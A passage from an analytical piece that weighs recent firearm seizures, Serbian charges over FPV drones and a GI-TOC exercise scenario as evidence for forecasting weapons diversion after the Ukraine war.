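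The European Commission's *Over 2,800 illegal firearms and 40,000 pieces of ammunition seized* (2026) describes a two-week police operation in Europe and Asia and reports high levels of trafficking in weapons from conflicts. The guns could have come from many wars, and those from Armenia included Soviet-era models, so the seizures should barely change a forecast for Ukrainian drones. If police repeat the operation after a ceasefire and count drones and warheads separately, comparing the results would be much more useful.

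The Serbian charges deserve the most weight of the three, because they concern FPV drones and explosives and will be tested in court. They do not settle the first question, since the drones allegedly came from Russia and were moved during the war. If the trial shows that a government sent the drones, the forecast needs a separate line for state transfers. If it shows that soldiers sold them, analysts should raise their estimate of the share diverted from Russian stocks, which still has almost no evidence behind it.

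A dramatic seizure in a European city would probably have more political effect than any of these signs. In the scenario GI-TOC used for its exercise, French police find four Javelin missiles near Paris, a Russian disinformation campaign follows, and there are calls in Washington to suspend reconstruction aid. But a forecast that already gives a 70 percent chance of at least one proven drone case shouldn't change much when one occurs. Officials who publish that probability in advance will find it easier to explain why a single seizure doesn't mean their controls have failed.
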